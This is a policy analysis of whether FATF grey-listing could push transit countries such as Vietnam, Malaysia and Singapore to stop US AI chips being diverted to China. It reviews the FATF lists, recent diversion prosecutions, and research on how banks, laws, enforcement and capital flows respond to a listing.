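# FATF grey-listing as pressure on countries through which AI chips are diverted

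## What the grey list is, and how AI chips pass through third countries

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is the intergovernmental body that sets global standards against money laundering and reviews whether countries meet them. It publishes a list of countries that have serious weaknesses in their controls and have agreed to fix them by set dates. The list's official name is "jurisdictions under increased monitoring", but nearly everyone calls it the grey list. Many governments have changed their laws to get off it.

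AI chips are high-performance processors, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), that companies use to train and run AI models. The United States restricts their sale to China, but some still get there through other countries when a trader sends them to a buyer or country other than the one declared. This is called diversion. American prosecutors can charge the people involved, but American inspectors cannot enter a foreign warehouse without the host government's consent. Stopping diversion therefore depends a good deal on how hard the governments of these transit hubs try. Grey-listing has pushed governments to do more to police dirty money, and it might conceivably push them to do more about chip diversion as well.

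### The FATF, its standards and its two lists

The G7 governments set up the FATF in Paris in 1989. It now has about forty members, including the United States, China, Japan, India and the larger European economies, along with two regional organisations, the European Commission and the Gulf Cooperation Council. Singapore, Malaysia and Hong Kong are members. Vietnam and Taiwan are not, but they belong to the Asia/Pacific Group on Money Laundering, one of several regional bodies that hold their own members to the same standards. With these bodies, the network includes more than 200 jurisdictions and observers, according to the FATF (2026). A country can therefore be grey-listed whether or not it is an FATF member. Turkey and South Africa, both members, have spent time on the list.

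The standards are 40 Recommendations, which deal almost entirely with money rather than goods. Countries must make money laundering a crime (Recommendation 3), and banks must find out who their customers are (Recommendation 10) and report suspicious transactions (Recommendation 20). Other Recommendations cover targeted financial sanctions, which are orders to freeze the assets of named people or firms and deny them funds. Others cover proliferation financing, which means money or financial services for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons and their delivery.

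Experts from other countries check all this in a mutual evaluation, which rates both technical compliance and effectiveness. The technical compliance ratings, one for each Recommendation, show whether the country has the required laws and agencies. The effectiveness ratings show whether those laws and agencies work, and cover eleven Immediate Outcomes, each rated high, substantial, moderate or low. Immediate Outcome 1 covers whether the authorities understand the country's risks, Immediate Outcome 7 whether they investigate and prosecute money laundering, and Immediate Outcome 11 whether they keep funds from people involved in weapons proliferation. Countries find it much easier to pass laws than to use them, and their effectiveness ratings are on average less than half as strong as their technical ones, according to the Basel Institute on Governance's *FATF grey list* (2025), an article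 adapted from the Swiss non-profit's yearly index of laundering risk.

The same article sets out the results that put a country in line for listing. Any one of these is enough:

- 15 or more Recommendations rated non-compliant or only partially compliant;
- a rating that poor on at least three of six core Recommendations, which cover the crimes of money laundering and terrorist financing, terrorism sanctions, customer checks, record keeping and reports of suspicious transactions;
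- low or moderate ratings on nine or more of the eleven Immediate Outcomes, at least two of them low;
- low ratings on six or more Immediate Outcomes.

After a bad evaluation, a government usually has a year or more to fix the faults before the FATF can grey-list the country. The FATF gives priority to high-income countries and those with more than $10 billion of broad money (roughly, cash plus bank deposits), and it mostly leaves out the least developed countries. Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Vietnam are all far above the $10 billion threshold.

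A country on the list has an action plan to complete. Kuwait, which the FATF added in February 2026, has to do three things: get estate agents and dealers in precious metals to report suspicious deals, make its register of company owners accurate, and bring more money-laundering cases over currency carried across its borders.

The FATF's black list, formally titled "High-Risk Jurisdictions subject to a Call for Action", is much harsher than the grey list. It has three countries on it, North Korea, Iran and Myanmar. According to the Finnish financial supervisor's summary of the year's decisions, FIN-FSA's *International cooperation* (2026), the FATF calls for enhanced due diligence for all three, which means closer checks on customers and transactions. For North Korea and Iran, it also calls for countermeasures. For example, banks are to end their correspondent relationships with North Korean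 banks, which means they stop making payments abroad on those banks' behalf.

The FATF asks for none of this for grey-listed countries. In its June statement, the FATF (2026) wrote that it "does not call for the application of enhanced due diligence measures" to them. It encourages governments to consider its findings when they assess risk, and it discourages de-risking, in which banks cut off whole groups of customers or countries instead of judging each case. Governments can go further. Britain used to require extra checks for countries on either list, but it narrowed that duty to the black list on 30 June 2026, according to HM Treasury's *Money Laundering Advisory Notice* (2026). Any harm from a grey-listing therefore comes from how banks, investors and other governments choose to respond.

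The FATF revises both lists every February, June and October. The June edition of *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) named 22 jurisdictions. On 30 October 2026 the FATF removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco, and added none. The remaining 18 are Angola, Bolivia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Cameroon, Haiti, Iraq, Kenya, Kuwait, Laos, Lebanon, Nepal, Papua New Guinea, South Sudan, Syria, Venezuela, Vietnam, the British Virgin Islands and Yemen.

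Vietnam is the country on the grey list that matters for chips. Ghosh and Strohecker (2026) reported for Reuters, in *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'*, that the October meeting had warned Vietnam about its slow progress. According to the FIN-FSA summary, the FATF expressed "significant concern" about the pace of reform there. The FATF will consider next steps if it sees no tangible improvement by its next meeting, in February 2027.

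### Export controls and the countries in between

Since 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, has limited China's access to advanced chips made with American technology. Sellers need a licence to send China chips above a certain level of performance, and the Bureau can refuse to grant one. The US has changed the performance threshold more than once since then, but it has kept the licensing system. The rules also cover complete servers containing the chips, and they still apply after the first sale. A Malaysian firm that has lawfully bought restricted servers needs American permission to resell them to a Chinese customer, but the Malaysian government has no general duty to enforce American law.

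Diverted chips tend to pass through places that already trade heavily in electronics, mainly because an order for hundreds of servers looks normal there. Malaysia and Singapore have many data centres, Taiwan assembles much of the world's server hardware, and all three ship enormous volumes of electronics. A commentary from Singapore's Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy (2026) adds that restricted chips are worth a great deal, demand for them stays strong where supply is tight, and the perceived chance of getting caught has been low. Customs officers in an efficient port also see goods more clearly on arrival and departure than in between, and smugglers benefit from the same speed and trust that attract legitimate traders to Singapore. The commentary is an opinion article and doesn't estimate how much passes through, but its reasoning seems sound.

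In the highest-profile American prosecution, federal prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed an indictment on 19 March 2026 against three people linked to Super Micro Computer, a Californian server maker. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* names them as Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a US citizen who co-founded the company, and Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, both citizens of Taiwan. Agents arrested Liaw and Sun, while Chang was a fugitive. According to Fortune (2026), Super Micro said that the indictment named neither the company nor its chief executive.

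Prosecutors allege that the three sold servers containing Nvidia's advanced chips to an unnamed Southeast Asian company and arranged for the hardware to go on to customers in China (Bloomberg, *Super Micro Co-Founder Charged With Smuggling, Departs Board*, 2026). The servers often passed through Super Micro's own facilities in Taiwan on their way to the Southeast Asian company.

The $2.5 billion in headlines about the case is the value of the servers that the Southeast Asian company bought under the arrangement in 2024 and 2025, according to eWeek's *Super Micro Execs Charged in $2.5B Scheme to Ship Nvidia AI Servers*. The article separately reports that about $510 million of servers allegedly went to China in a three-week period between late April and mid-May 2025. The $2.5 billion is best read as the value of sales through the alleged channel, not of servers traced to Chinese data centres.

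In October 2026 Sun, a contractor, pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to violate US export controls and to smuggle goods out of the United States (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026), and Sun's plea does not establish anyone else's guilt.

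C4ADS is a Washington non-profit that traces illicit networks through public records. In a September 2026 report, it used trade data to identify 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025 (C4ADS, 2026). The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total, an average of about $270,000 each, which is roughly the price of one high-end AI server. C4ADS also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had procured at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. These findings are analysts' inferences from records, and no court has tested them.

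If prosecutors are right, the Super Micro channel carried about 38 times as much value in three weeks as C4ADS found in total across three years of trade data. C4ADS considers its totals almost certainly too low because it counted only chips that the documents mention explicitly. A likely explanation for the rest of the gap is that the largest sums move through a few large corporate buyers whose paperwork looks ordinary.

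C4ADS examined Megaspeed International, a Singapore company that imported $4.6 billion of hardware from 2022 to 2025. Press reports describe it as the largest importer of Nvidia products in Southeast Asia, and C4ADS concluded that its ultimate owners may have ties to China. Importing hardware is legal, so the $4.6 billion does not show how much was diverted. On 8 December 2026, US prosecutors unsealed an indictment over some of this trade, alleging that a Chinese electronics executive working on Megaspeed's behalf conspired with other businessmen to divert Nvidia-equipped servers to China (PBS News, *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips*, 2026).

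The evidence against particular places is uneven:

- **Malaysia, Vietnam and India** appear in the shipments that C4ADS traced. Malaysia has since introduced a permit for exports of American AI chips.
- **Thailand** is the alleged route in another case from March 2026. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* concerns three people who allegedly sought millions of dollars' worth of chips from a Californian company to ship to China.
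- **Singapore** is Megaspeed's home, and the Lee Kuan Yew School commentary reports that the wider Super Micro investigation has identified it as part of the grey market. Singapore has also brought prosecutions of its own.
- **Taiwan** comes into the Super Micro case as a stop on the way to the buyer.
- **Hong Kong** is closer to a destination than a transit hub, since US export rules treat it as part of China.
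- **The United Arab Emirates** often turns up in discussions of chip smuggling, but the routes in these American cases and in the C4ADS shipments do not run through it. It matters more as a test of the grey list, on which it spent two years.

Of these places, only Vietnam is on the grey list today. It joined in June 2023, so it was listed for most of the period C4ADS studied. Fifty shipments across three countries are far too few to tell whether the listing affected the traffic.

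### From a listing to a stopped shipment

For the grey list to reduce diversion, three things have to happen in order. Listing, or the fear of it, has to hurt a country enough for its government to care. The government then has to investigate and prosecute as well as pass new statutes, and that enforcement has to cover chip diversion.

The chain can break at any of these points. A rich country with strong banks might ignore a listing, since the FATF doesn't ask anyone to apply extra checks. A government that does feel pressure might pass the required laws but not enforce them, and the gap between technical and effectiveness ratings suggests that this is common. Or it might enforce them seriously, but against something other than chip diversion. Kuwait could complete all three items on its action plan without inspecting a single shipment of servers. If each of the three links independently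 had a 50% chance of holding, the whole chain would hold one time in eight.

The idea is plausible because the hardware is expensive. Somebody paid for $2.5 billion of servers, and payments of that size normally go through banks. A bank that asked who really owned the buyer and where the money came from might have noticed something odd. The FATF spends much of its effort getting countries to make banks ask those questions. But money-laundering laws deal with the proceeds of crime, and the money used to buy a diverted server may come from a legal source.

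## How listing presses governments, and whether laws and enforcement follow

Governments hurry to leave the grey list, although a listed country pays no fine and keeps its vote in every international body it belongs to. The FATF also discourages banks from cutting listed countries off. The best-known explanation for the hurry is what Julia Morse, a political scientist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, calls unofficial market enforcement. The FATF publishes the names, and banks punish the countries named, mostly to protect themselves.

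### How banks turn a list into pressure

Banks have little natural reason to turn customers away. They do it because regulators fine them for failing to check who their customers are or to look harder at the risky ones. In a book talk for the UCLA Burkle Center, Morse put fines for anti-money-laundering failures at close to $2 billion in 2021, and cited Standard Chartered's $1.1 billion penalty for money laundering and sanctions breaches. The rules leave banks to work out which customers are risky. A customer's country is an easy clue, but officials don't agree on what makes a country risky. The United States, for example, has strong laws, yet so much money passes through it that even a 1% criminal share would be an enormous sum.

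Banks can easily use the grey list in compliance checks because it is public and can be entered in a risk model as a simple yes or no. It also rests on evaluations with published cut-offs, which a bank can cite to its regulator to justify relying on the list. Banks have good reason to be stricter than the FATF asks, because a possible fine for checking a Vietnamese payment too little is worse for them than annoying a customer by checking too closely.

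In Morse's account, payments into and out of a listed country then take longer and cost more. Some foreign banks decide that a small market isn't worth the paperwork and leave. After Mauritius was listed in 2020, banks there delayed payments while they made extra checks, according to *The impact of grey listing by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF)* (Maslen 2023), an evidence review for the anti-corruption research centre U4. Trade can also suffer, because exporters often rely on banks to finance shipments or guarantee payment. *International Institutions and Spillover Effects* (Morse 2020) found that international cooperation on bank rules was associated with significant declines in exports. That paper covers financial regulation in general, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the grey list, but more expensive trade finance would quickly affect a transit hub, whose economy depends on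 moving goods.

In the last step, those who bear the higher costs complain to their own government. They include local banks, the companies that use them and families who receive money from relatives abroad. Banks usually resist regulation, but in a listed country they may lobby for more of it, because new laws are the way off the list. Morse found that national banking associations often alerted senior politicians, who might never have heard of the FATF. In the Philippines, where many families live partly on money sent home by workers abroad, the remittance industry pushed for reform. *Demystifying the Financial Action Task Force* (Zerden, 2022), a review of Morse's book *The Bankers' Blacklist*, takes from it the point that a listed government can't lobby the FATF to call off the banks, because the FATF never ordered them to act.

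The Philippine case also suggests a limit to the pressure that grey-listing itself creates. Foreign banks' lending to the country barely changed when the FATF first grey-listed it, but fell steeply later, when the FATF threatened to move it to a harsher category. Turkey's borrowing from foreign banks fell as well, but the FATF was also threatening to suspend Turkey's membership. Two cases can't prove much, but in both of them the threat of something worse may have caused much of the fall in lending. Vietnam could soon provide another case, if the FATF acts on its warning about slow reform there.

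Researchers disagree about how much a listing costs a country, but fear of the losses may be enough to create political pressure for reform. According to *Economic impact of FATF Greylisting* (2024), a study of listings between 2000 and 2019, businesses, civil society groups and governments all used the harm they expected as an argument for reform. After South Africa's listing in 2023, the head of a large business association reportedly warned of losses of up to 3% of GDP if the country stayed on the list for long. The rating agency S&P had expected only a "muted" effect on South African banks, but a finance minister trying to pass a bill will naturally cite the 3% figure.

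Some of the extra checking is compulsory. The European Union keeps its own list of high-risk non-member countries, and European banks must scrutinise business with them more closely. Maslen explains that the European Commission starts from the FATF's lists and then makes its own assessment. Most research on grey-listing dates from before Britain narrowed its own requirement for closer scrutiny, so it describes a grey list with somewhat more legal force than today's.

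Shame can put pressure on governments separately from economic cost. The Italian economist Donato Masciandaro has modelled lax financial regulation as a policy that some governments choose because money whose owners want to avoid scrutiny still brings fees and jobs. A listing then stigmatizes the country. Respectable customers leave or demand better terms, lax rules stop being profitable, and the government tightens them. Morse describes a similar effect, noting that listing places a middle-income economy alongside Yemen and Syria. The stigma could also backfire, since a public list of countries with weak controls helps people who want to exploit them.

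### Which governments should feel it most

If Morse is right, a listing should hurt most where the economy depends heavily on foreign banks. Her own data fit this, since the countries that changed their laws fastest were those where cross-border banking mattered most. Small island states are the extreme case. Caribbean countries that once had four or five international banks now often have one, and for a while no foreign bank would serve Vanuatu or Nauru. Morse attributes the general retreat of these banks to several causes, including stricter capital rules after the financial crisis, so the grey list is only partly to blame.

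By contrast, FATF grey-listed Croatia in 2023, and the Basel Institute on Governance judged that listing did relatively little harm to its economy and banks. S&P raised the country's credit rating while it was listed. As an EU member, Croatia had an advantage that no Asian transit hub has, because the EU's own list of high-risk countries covers only non-members.

Political weight should matter too, because FATF members decide together which countries to list, but the evidence is mixed. After two additions in early 2024, Sub-Saharan African countries made up 12 of the 21 on the list, according to the British think tank RUSI's *The FATF Gains Momentum in Breaking Africa's Cycle of Grey Listing*. The FATF didn't list Germany or Brazil, though both took longer than some listed countries to pass comprehensive laws against terrorist financing. But Zerden quotes Morse's finding that at least eighteen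 official US allies have appeared on the list, which suggests that an alliance with the US offers limited protection. The FATF listed Turkey even though it is in NATO. The largest economies seem fairly safe from listing, but middle-sized countries can be listed even if they have powerful allies.

Singapore, Malaysia and Taiwan depend on trade, and Singapore also depends on international banking, so a listing could cost them a lot. Their regulators are capable and know what evaluators look for. If a listing became likely, they would probably use the year or so of warning to fix the weaknesses evaluators had found. This pressure can work on a country that is never listed, and studies that compare listed countries with unlisted ones will tend to miss it. But it only pushes governments to fix what the FATF assesses.

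### New laws come quickly

The strongest evidence that listing works concerns laws against financing terrorism. After the attacks of September 2001, governments agreed that such laws mattered, but many passed laws with large gaps. In 2009, about 20 countries had what Morse counts as a strong law. The FATF published its first list in its current style in February 2010, and about five years later more than 100 countries had such a law.

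That rise could have many causes, so comparing listed and unlisted countries is more useful. In 2009, none of the countries that the FATF later listed had a strong law, compared with about 20% of those it never listed. Morse estimates that after 60 months, a listed country had a close to 100% probability of having adopted a strong law, compared with about 25% for an unlisted country.

Morse also says that listed countries were eight times as likely to adopt such a law. The estimated shares with a law after 60 months, 100% and 25%, differ only fourfold, but they are roughly consistent with this figure if it refers to the rate of adoption in any given month. If 75% of unlisted countries still lack a law after 60 months, a rate eight times as high would leave 0.75 to the power of eight, or about 10%, of listed countries without one. The other 90% would have passed it, which is close to Morse's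 estimate of 100%.

In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), Morse concludes that listing raised the cost of not complying and significantly increased the number of states with terrorist-financing laws. She links this to the behaviour of banks. She measured cross-border liabilities, the money that a country's banks owe to banks abroad, and found that foreign banks moved resources away from listed states.

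The listed countries started behind and overtook the rest, so chance or a general trend is unlikely to explain the whole gap. But the FATF didn't choose them at random. Every government on the grey list has already agreed to reform, while many unlisted ones have not. The FATF also asked these countries for strong terrorist-financing laws, among other things. Morse's result therefore shows that governments do what is required to get off the list, at least when that means passing a law.

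The law against terrorist financing was also fairly easy to pass because few voters or companies would oppose it. Controls on AI chips would bother data-centre developers, freight firms and the ministries that court them, and some governments would see the controls as enforcing US policy on Washington's behalf. A country that gave in to pressure on terrorist financing within five years might resist pressure on chips for much longer.

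Across the wider record, too, most listed countries have made the reforms the FATF required. By June 2023 it had reviewed more than 125 jurisdictions and publicly identified 98 of them, of which 72 (73%) had since made the reforms, according to Maslen. The remainder included countries such as South Africa and Nigeria that had been listed only four months earlier. However, the FATF both sets the reforms and judges whether countries have made them, and a country's compliance can lapse after it passes.

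Uganda, for example, agreed an action plan with the FATF in February 2014, amended its money-laundering and terrorism laws several times, set up a financial intelligence unit to receive banks' reports of suspicious transactions, and left the grey list in November 2017. The FATF put it back on the list in February 2020, after evaluators had found it non-compliant with 21 of the 40 Recommendations. The Basel Institute notes that Cambodia, Nicaragua, Panama and Pakistan have also been listed more than once.

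### Enforcement is slower, and heavier pressure often sits behind it

Governments can change their laws in a few months, but enforcement takes longer because investigators need training, prosecutors need evidence that will hold up in court, and the targets sometimes have friends in government. Turkey, Pakistan and South Africa all reformed under FATF pressure, but other forces also contributed, and these differed by country.

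Turkey was slow to fix its terrorist-financing law even though it had been an FATF member for years. According to Morse, grey-listing alone was not enough, and the government acted only after the FATF threatened to suspend Turkey's membership. The reform did not give Turkey a system that satisfied the next set of evaluators, and the FATF grey-listed the country again from October 2021 to June 2024.

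The FATF grey-listed Pakistan in June 2018. The IMF made getting off the list a condition of a $6 billion bailout, and its representative in the country said publicly that failure to do so put the deal at risk. Maslen reports the argument that listing worked better on Pakistan because the country relied so heavily on international financial assistance. Enforcement reached people whom the state had long left alone. In February 2020, a few days before an FATF meeting, a court in Lahore convicted Hafiz Saeed, the founder of the militant group Lashkar-e-Taiba, of terrorist-financing offences. The conviction may have been timed for the meeting, but the court did sentence him to prison. Pakistan left the list in October 2022.

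South Africa had no bailout at stake. Evaluators gave it a poor report in 2021, and it passed a broad amendment to its financial-crime laws in December 2022, two months before the FATF listed it. It also created a Fusion Centre to bring its financial-crime agencies together and budgeted 14 billion rand (about $740 million) for agencies that fight financial crime. But in its statement of February 2025, two years into the listing, the FATF still wanted South Africa to show a sustained rise in investigations and prosecutions of serious and complex money laundering. According to Vixio's *African Nations' Removal From FATF Grey List Offers Boost To Region*, South Africa left the list on 24 October 2025, together with Nigeria, Burkina Faso and Mozambique.

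Of the three countries, South Africa offers the most encouraging evidence that listing can change what police and prosecutors do. It passed laws quickly, but the FATF also required cases before it would delist the country. It is hard to say how much listing alone achieved in Turkey, which also faced a suspension threat, or in Pakistan, which also had an IMF loan at stake. Singapore and Malaysia have no IMF programme, so they would not face that added pressure.

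Comparable counts of money-laundering prosecutions before and after listing would help a great deal in judging whether enforcement follows. Maslen's review covers Pakistan and South Africa in some detail, but its evidence on enforcement consists of new laws, agencies and budgets, not prosecution counts. Evidence from Nigeria suggests that even these counts could make a government's enforcement look better than it is. *Strengthening Nigeria's anti-money laundering framework*, a Lancaster University policy brief, found that investigations and prosecutions had not led to a corresponding level of convictions, and that courts judged these cases inconsistently.

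### Reform for show

Some scholars think much of this activity is for the assessors' benefit. In *Do Things Fall Apart?*, Azinge-Egbiri, Malala and Masciandaro (2024) argue that there is a "stigma paradox", in which the stigma that should push a country towards real reform occasionally produces superficial compliance, with the government doing just enough to get delisted. They also think the FATF's choice of countries is biased against developing ones, and that international institutions should pay less attention to the lists. The Commonwealth Lawyers Association likewise says that the African countries it looked at, which spent an average of about three years on the list, have persistent difficulty turning formal compliance into working systems.

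Nothing about this is irrational. Suppose real reform would cost a government 10, counting money, lost business and angry supporters, while a cosmetic version would cost 2. Let L be the total cost of staying on the list, and q the chance that the FATF accepts the cosmetic version. The government then has three options:

- doing nothing costs L;
- real reform costs 10;
- cosmetic reform costs 2 + (1 − q)L, because a government that fails to convince the assessors stays on the list.

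If q is 80%, cosmetic reform is the best option for a purely calculating government whenever L is between 2.5 and 40. The government would choose real reform only if a listing hurt it more than four times as much as the reform would. If q is only 20%, cosmetic reform is never the best option, and the same government reforms properly once L exceeds 10. These numbers are invented, but they show why careful inspection can matter more than a harsher penalty.

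The FATF can reply that it has improved its inspections for this reason. It introduced effectiveness ratings in the round of evaluations that began in 2013 and gives them more weight in the current round. In terms of the calculation, the FATF has been trying to lower q. South Africa's long wait for removal suggests that it has had some success, since a parliament can't produce complex money-laundering prosecutions just by passing laws.

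Uganda shows that the safeguard can fail, because it left the list in 2017, well after the FATF had begun to rate effectiveness. The FATF did catch the failure a few years later. A deeper problem is that experts disagree about what an effective system looks like. Morse regards the FATF as one of the first international organisations to attempt such ratings, and says it is still working out how to do them. Evaluators visit briefly and depend a good deal on records that the government supplies. They can ask for more cases, but it is harder for them to tell whether the police have pursued the ones that matter.

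That weakness could keep grey-listing from curbing chip diversion. A customs service under pressure to produce money-laundering cases would sensibly start with travellers carrying undeclared cash, who are much easier to catch and convict than a server buyer with a real company and a good lawyer.

### Whether there is less crime

Evidence that listing reduces crime is much weaker than evidence that it changes laws. Zerden regrets that Morse's book doesn't examine whether the FATF's standards and lists reduce illicit flows of money, and notes that Morse calls the question crucial for further research. Any effect on money laundering is hard to measure because nobody has good figures on how much of it there is.

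Terrorist attacks are easier to count, and researchers have found conflicting patterns. Morse says that countries that adopt comprehensive terrorist-financing laws later have fewer attacks and deaths. She adds that this is only a correlation, since a government worried enough to pass such a law is probably taking other measures too.

Insight Threat Intelligence's *Greylisted and Red Flags* (2025) is gloomier, finding that terrorism was still rising three years after a country was listed. The analysis used Morse's listing data, extended to 2018, and a negative binomial regression, which suits counts that vary widely between countries. It related the number of attacks, deaths and injuries to whether a country had been on an FATF list three years earlier, controlling for several factors, including remittances and regulatory quality. The relationship was statistically significant in seven of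 the eight models.

This doesn't show that listing makes terrorism worse, because the FATF is more likely to list countries with serious security problems. A country where an insurgency is growing may well have more attacks three years later, whatever its banks do. Insight Threat Intelligence calls its findings preliminary and doesn't want the FATF to abandon the process. The same kind of selection, working in the opposite direction, may explain Morse's more encouraging pattern, so both results are weak evidence about the effects of listing.

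Prosecution counts are a poor measure of crime in grey-listed countries because of what the FATF demands. Kuwait's action plan calls for more cases over cash carried across borders. Nigeria's required its financial intelligence unit to pass more information to investigators. When a government has to show a higher number to get off the list, the number will tend to rise. The police may be working harder, or there may be more crime to find. Prosecutors may also add a laundering charge to fraud cases they would have brought anyway, which raises the count without any additional defendants. Finding out whether crime fell would require a measure that doesn't depend on how hard the authorities are looking.

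Morse reports that the FATF's president told her the organisation wanted to focus more on asset recovery, meaning the freezing and confiscation of criminal money. Seizures are better evidence of enforcement than statutes are, because criminals lose money. But seizure totals leave out money the authorities didn't find, and a high total could reflect good policing or a lot of crime.

Criminals can also get around tighter controls. Zerden warns that as banks tighten their checks, more illicit money may move through cryptocurrencies, hedge funds or hawala, an informal system in which brokers settle transfers among themselves. Chip traders can similarly switch countries. If pressure on Malaysia sent the same servers through Thailand, Malaysia's figures would improve, but just as many chips would reach China.

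## What statistical studies find about capital flows after listing

Estimates of how grey-listing affects capital inflows range from no measurable effect to a fall worth 7.6% of a country's GDP. Capital inflows are the money foreigners put into a country by buying its businesses, shares and bonds or lending to its banks and companies. If banks and investors avoid listed countries, as Morse argues, these inflows should fall after a listing.

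Researchers using monthly or quarterly data have usually found that capital inflows fall after a country is listed, so listing probably reduces them. The size of the effect is harder to establish because the best-known estimates rest on a few dozen listings at most. The units of these estimates are also easy to confuse.

### What yearly data missed

Most early studies found a small effect or none. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), an IMF working paper, summarises several of them.

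Robert Kudrle (2009) tested whether listing reduced a tax haven's share of offshore banking, studying 38 havens between 2000 and 2007. He used figures from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which collects statistics on cross-border lending, and found little systematic effect. However, the FATF listed more than a dozen places at once in June 2000, and if havens shrink together, each can lose business while keeping much the same share.

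Banks choosing their customers in 2003 also had less to fear, because they had not yet seen fines on the scale of those in the 2010s. *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows* (Collin, Cook and Soramäki, 2016) shows that American fines over money laundering and sanctions rose sharply after 2010. They peaked at $15 billion in 2014, of which the French bank BNP Paribas paid $8.9 billion for breaching sanctions on Iran.

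Farias and de Almeida (2014) studied 36 countries in Latin America and the Caribbean from 2000 to 2006, only seven of them listed. They found that listing reduced foreign direct investment (foreigners building or buying businesses) by 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points of GDP. Balakina, D'Andrea and Masciandaro (2017) studied 126 countries from 2000 to 2015, 29 of them listed. They found that listing had no effect on bank money coming in, but money going out rose by about 23% a year while a country was listed. These results give mixed support to Masciandaro's own theory that stigma drives customers away.

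Yearly figures can easily hide a short, sharp drop in capital inflows. Suppose the FATF lists a country in October and last-quarter inflows fall by 2% of that quarter's GDP. Over the calendar year, the loss is only about 0.5% of GDP, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary swings in investment.

Morse, by contrast, found that listing had a large effect between 2010 and 2015, reducing what a country's banks owed to banks abroad by 15 to 16%. But the FATF had listed only 10 of the 39 countries in her estimate. Lagarda and Verastegui (2026) note in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, an Inter-American Development Bank working paper, that estimates in this field are sensitive to which countries researchers include and how they define a listing. Morse's estimate could well be fragile because it includes so few listed countries.

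### Fewer payments arrive

Collin and colleagues counted cross-border payments instead of measuring investment. When a customer pays someone abroad, the customer's bank usually sends an instruction over SWIFT, a messaging network that banks share. The data gave the monthly number of these payments between every pair of connected countries from January 2004 to August 2014. The total peaked at more than 40 million a month.

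Collin and colleagues compared each listed country's payments before and during its listing with the change in other countries over the same months, allowing for each country's long-run trend. Listed countries received 7 to 10% fewer payments from the rest of the world, but the number they sent showed no consistent change. The researchers had publicly registered their hypotheses before running the tests, which makes it harder to search for a striking result, although their draft did not yet follow the registered plan in full.

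The number of payments is a weak guide to how much money stopped moving. In separate data, Collin and colleagues found that a 1% rise in the number of payments went with a rise of about 0.5% in their value. At that rough ratio, the listed countries would have received 3.5 to 5% less money. The count also leaves out trade finance, and the study found only limited evidence that listing affected trade.

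They also found that payments were more likely to decline when they came from countries whose own controls were weak. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that banks withdraw because they fear regulators, since banks in strictly supervised countries should then cut back most. Routing may be part of the explanation. Payments from small countries often pass through a correspondent bank in a big financial centre, and the SWIFT data record each leg separately, so they can't show which bank decided to cut back.

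Collin and colleagues also cite a British bank's estimate that the extra checks could add £7,000 to £20,000 to the cost of a correspondent account that normally cost no more than £2,400 to maintain. In a 2014 International Chamber of Commerce survey of 298 banks, over 31% said they had ended relationships because of rising compliance costs.

Losing correspondent banks seems to reduce a country's cross-border payments. Between 2012 and 2015, when a country lost 1% of its correspondent links, the value of those payments fell by about 1.3% on average. But banks also leave places where business is already shrinking, so falling payments probably caused some of the lost links.

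### Less investment comes in

Kida and Paetzold produced the largest well-known estimate. They used quarterly data from 2000 to 2017 on every kind of capital inflow, and their main estimate covers 81 mostly emerging and developing countries, 28 of them listed at some point. Inflows were lower by 7.6% of quarterly GDP around a listing, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.6% to 10.5%. FDI was lower by 3.0% of GDP, purchases of shares and bonds by 2.9%, and other flows, such as loans, by 3.6%. The parts add up to more than the total because Kida and Paetzold estimated each one separately.

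Capital moves for many reasons besides the FATF, so the study started with 2,842 variables that might explain the flows. It narrowed them down with the lasso, a form of regression that penalises large coefficients and so drops variables that add little. The study ran the lasso twice, once to find what predicts inflows and once to find what predicts a listing, and kept every variable that either run selected. A single search for predictors of inflows could miss a variable that mattered mainly because it made listing more likely.

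There are reasons to doubt this estimate. During the global financial crisis, 75% of the emerging and developing countries in the data had a smaller quarterly drop than this. FATF doesn't ask anyone to stop lending to grey-listed countries, so it would be surprising if listing did as much damage as that crisis did to most countries. The estimate also depends on how many quarters count as "around a listing". The main figure covers three quarters on either side, and the loss shrinks to 4.8% with only one quarter on either side. Quarters near a listing made up 0.7% of the sample, so a few countries that had large drops for other reasons could change the average a lot.

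The confidence interval describes uncertainty about the average loss, so individual countries' losses could be well outside it. Kida and Paetzold misread the interval when they write that most countries' losses fall within it.

### The drop on the listing date, and the partial recovery

Lagarda and Verastegui's study is the most recent and most thorough. They use capital-flow data from 2000 to 2024 for 86 countries, 45 of them listed. They also use records of bank payment messages from 2010 to 2017 and BIS figures on currency trading, and they test the data in several ways.

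Double machine learning controls for other factors that move capital, such as American interest rates, credit ratings and exchange rates. One model predicts a country's inflows from these factors, and another uses the same factors to predict whether the country is near a listing. Lagarda and Verastegui subtract each prediction from the actual outcome and test whether the remaining differences are correlated.

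Suppose the models predict inflows of 5% of GDP and a 10% chance of listing. The FATF then lists the country, and inflows are 3% of GDP. Inflows are 2 points below the prediction, and the listing, counted as 1, is 0.9 above its predicted probability. This case alone therefore suggests an effect of −2 ÷ 0.9, or about −2.2% of GDP. The published estimate combines thousands of country-quarters and gives most weight to those where the models predicted listing badly. Each model makes predictions for countries it was not trained on, so it cannot simply reproduce memorised data.

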